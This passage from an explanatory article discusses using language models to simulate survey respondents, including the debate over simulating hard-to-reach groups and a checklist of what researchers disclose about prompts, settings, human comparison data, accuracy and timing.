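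Researchers disagree more sharply about bolder proposals, such as simulating groups that are hard to reach, people from the past, or respondents who never tire of long questionnaires. These uses would be the most valuable because human answers are scarce or impossible to get, but without those answers nobody can properly check or correct the results. Hullman and colleagues also worry that cheap simulations will lead researchers to choose questions that models handle well over those that matter more.

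### What to disclose

The AAPOR task force has produced a disclosure tool, and Pew promises to describe any meaningful use of AI in a study's methodology section. For a simulation, readers need at least the following:

- **Source of the answers:** a statement next to the results that a model produced them, with the model's exact version and the date.
- **Task framing:** the full prompt, whether it asked for role-play, third-person prediction or a comparison, and the results of any other framing or wording that the researchers tried.
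- **Profiles:** where the information came from, what each profile contained, and which items the researchers removed because they gave away the answer.
- **Settings:** the temperature, the number of runs, the order of questions and options, whether the model saw its earlier answers, and whether it could search the web.
- **Conversion:** how replies became answers or percentages, and how many were unusable.
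- **Human data:** who the people were, how the researchers recruited them, how many declined, and whether their answers served to build, choose, correct or test the simulation.
- **Accuracy:** results against a simple baseline and a second human sample, for each group that the conclusions mention.
- **Correction:** the human-only, simulated and corrected estimates side by side, with the weight and the margin of error.
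- **Timing:** which predictions and thresholds the researchers fixed before seeing human answers, and what they changed afterwards.
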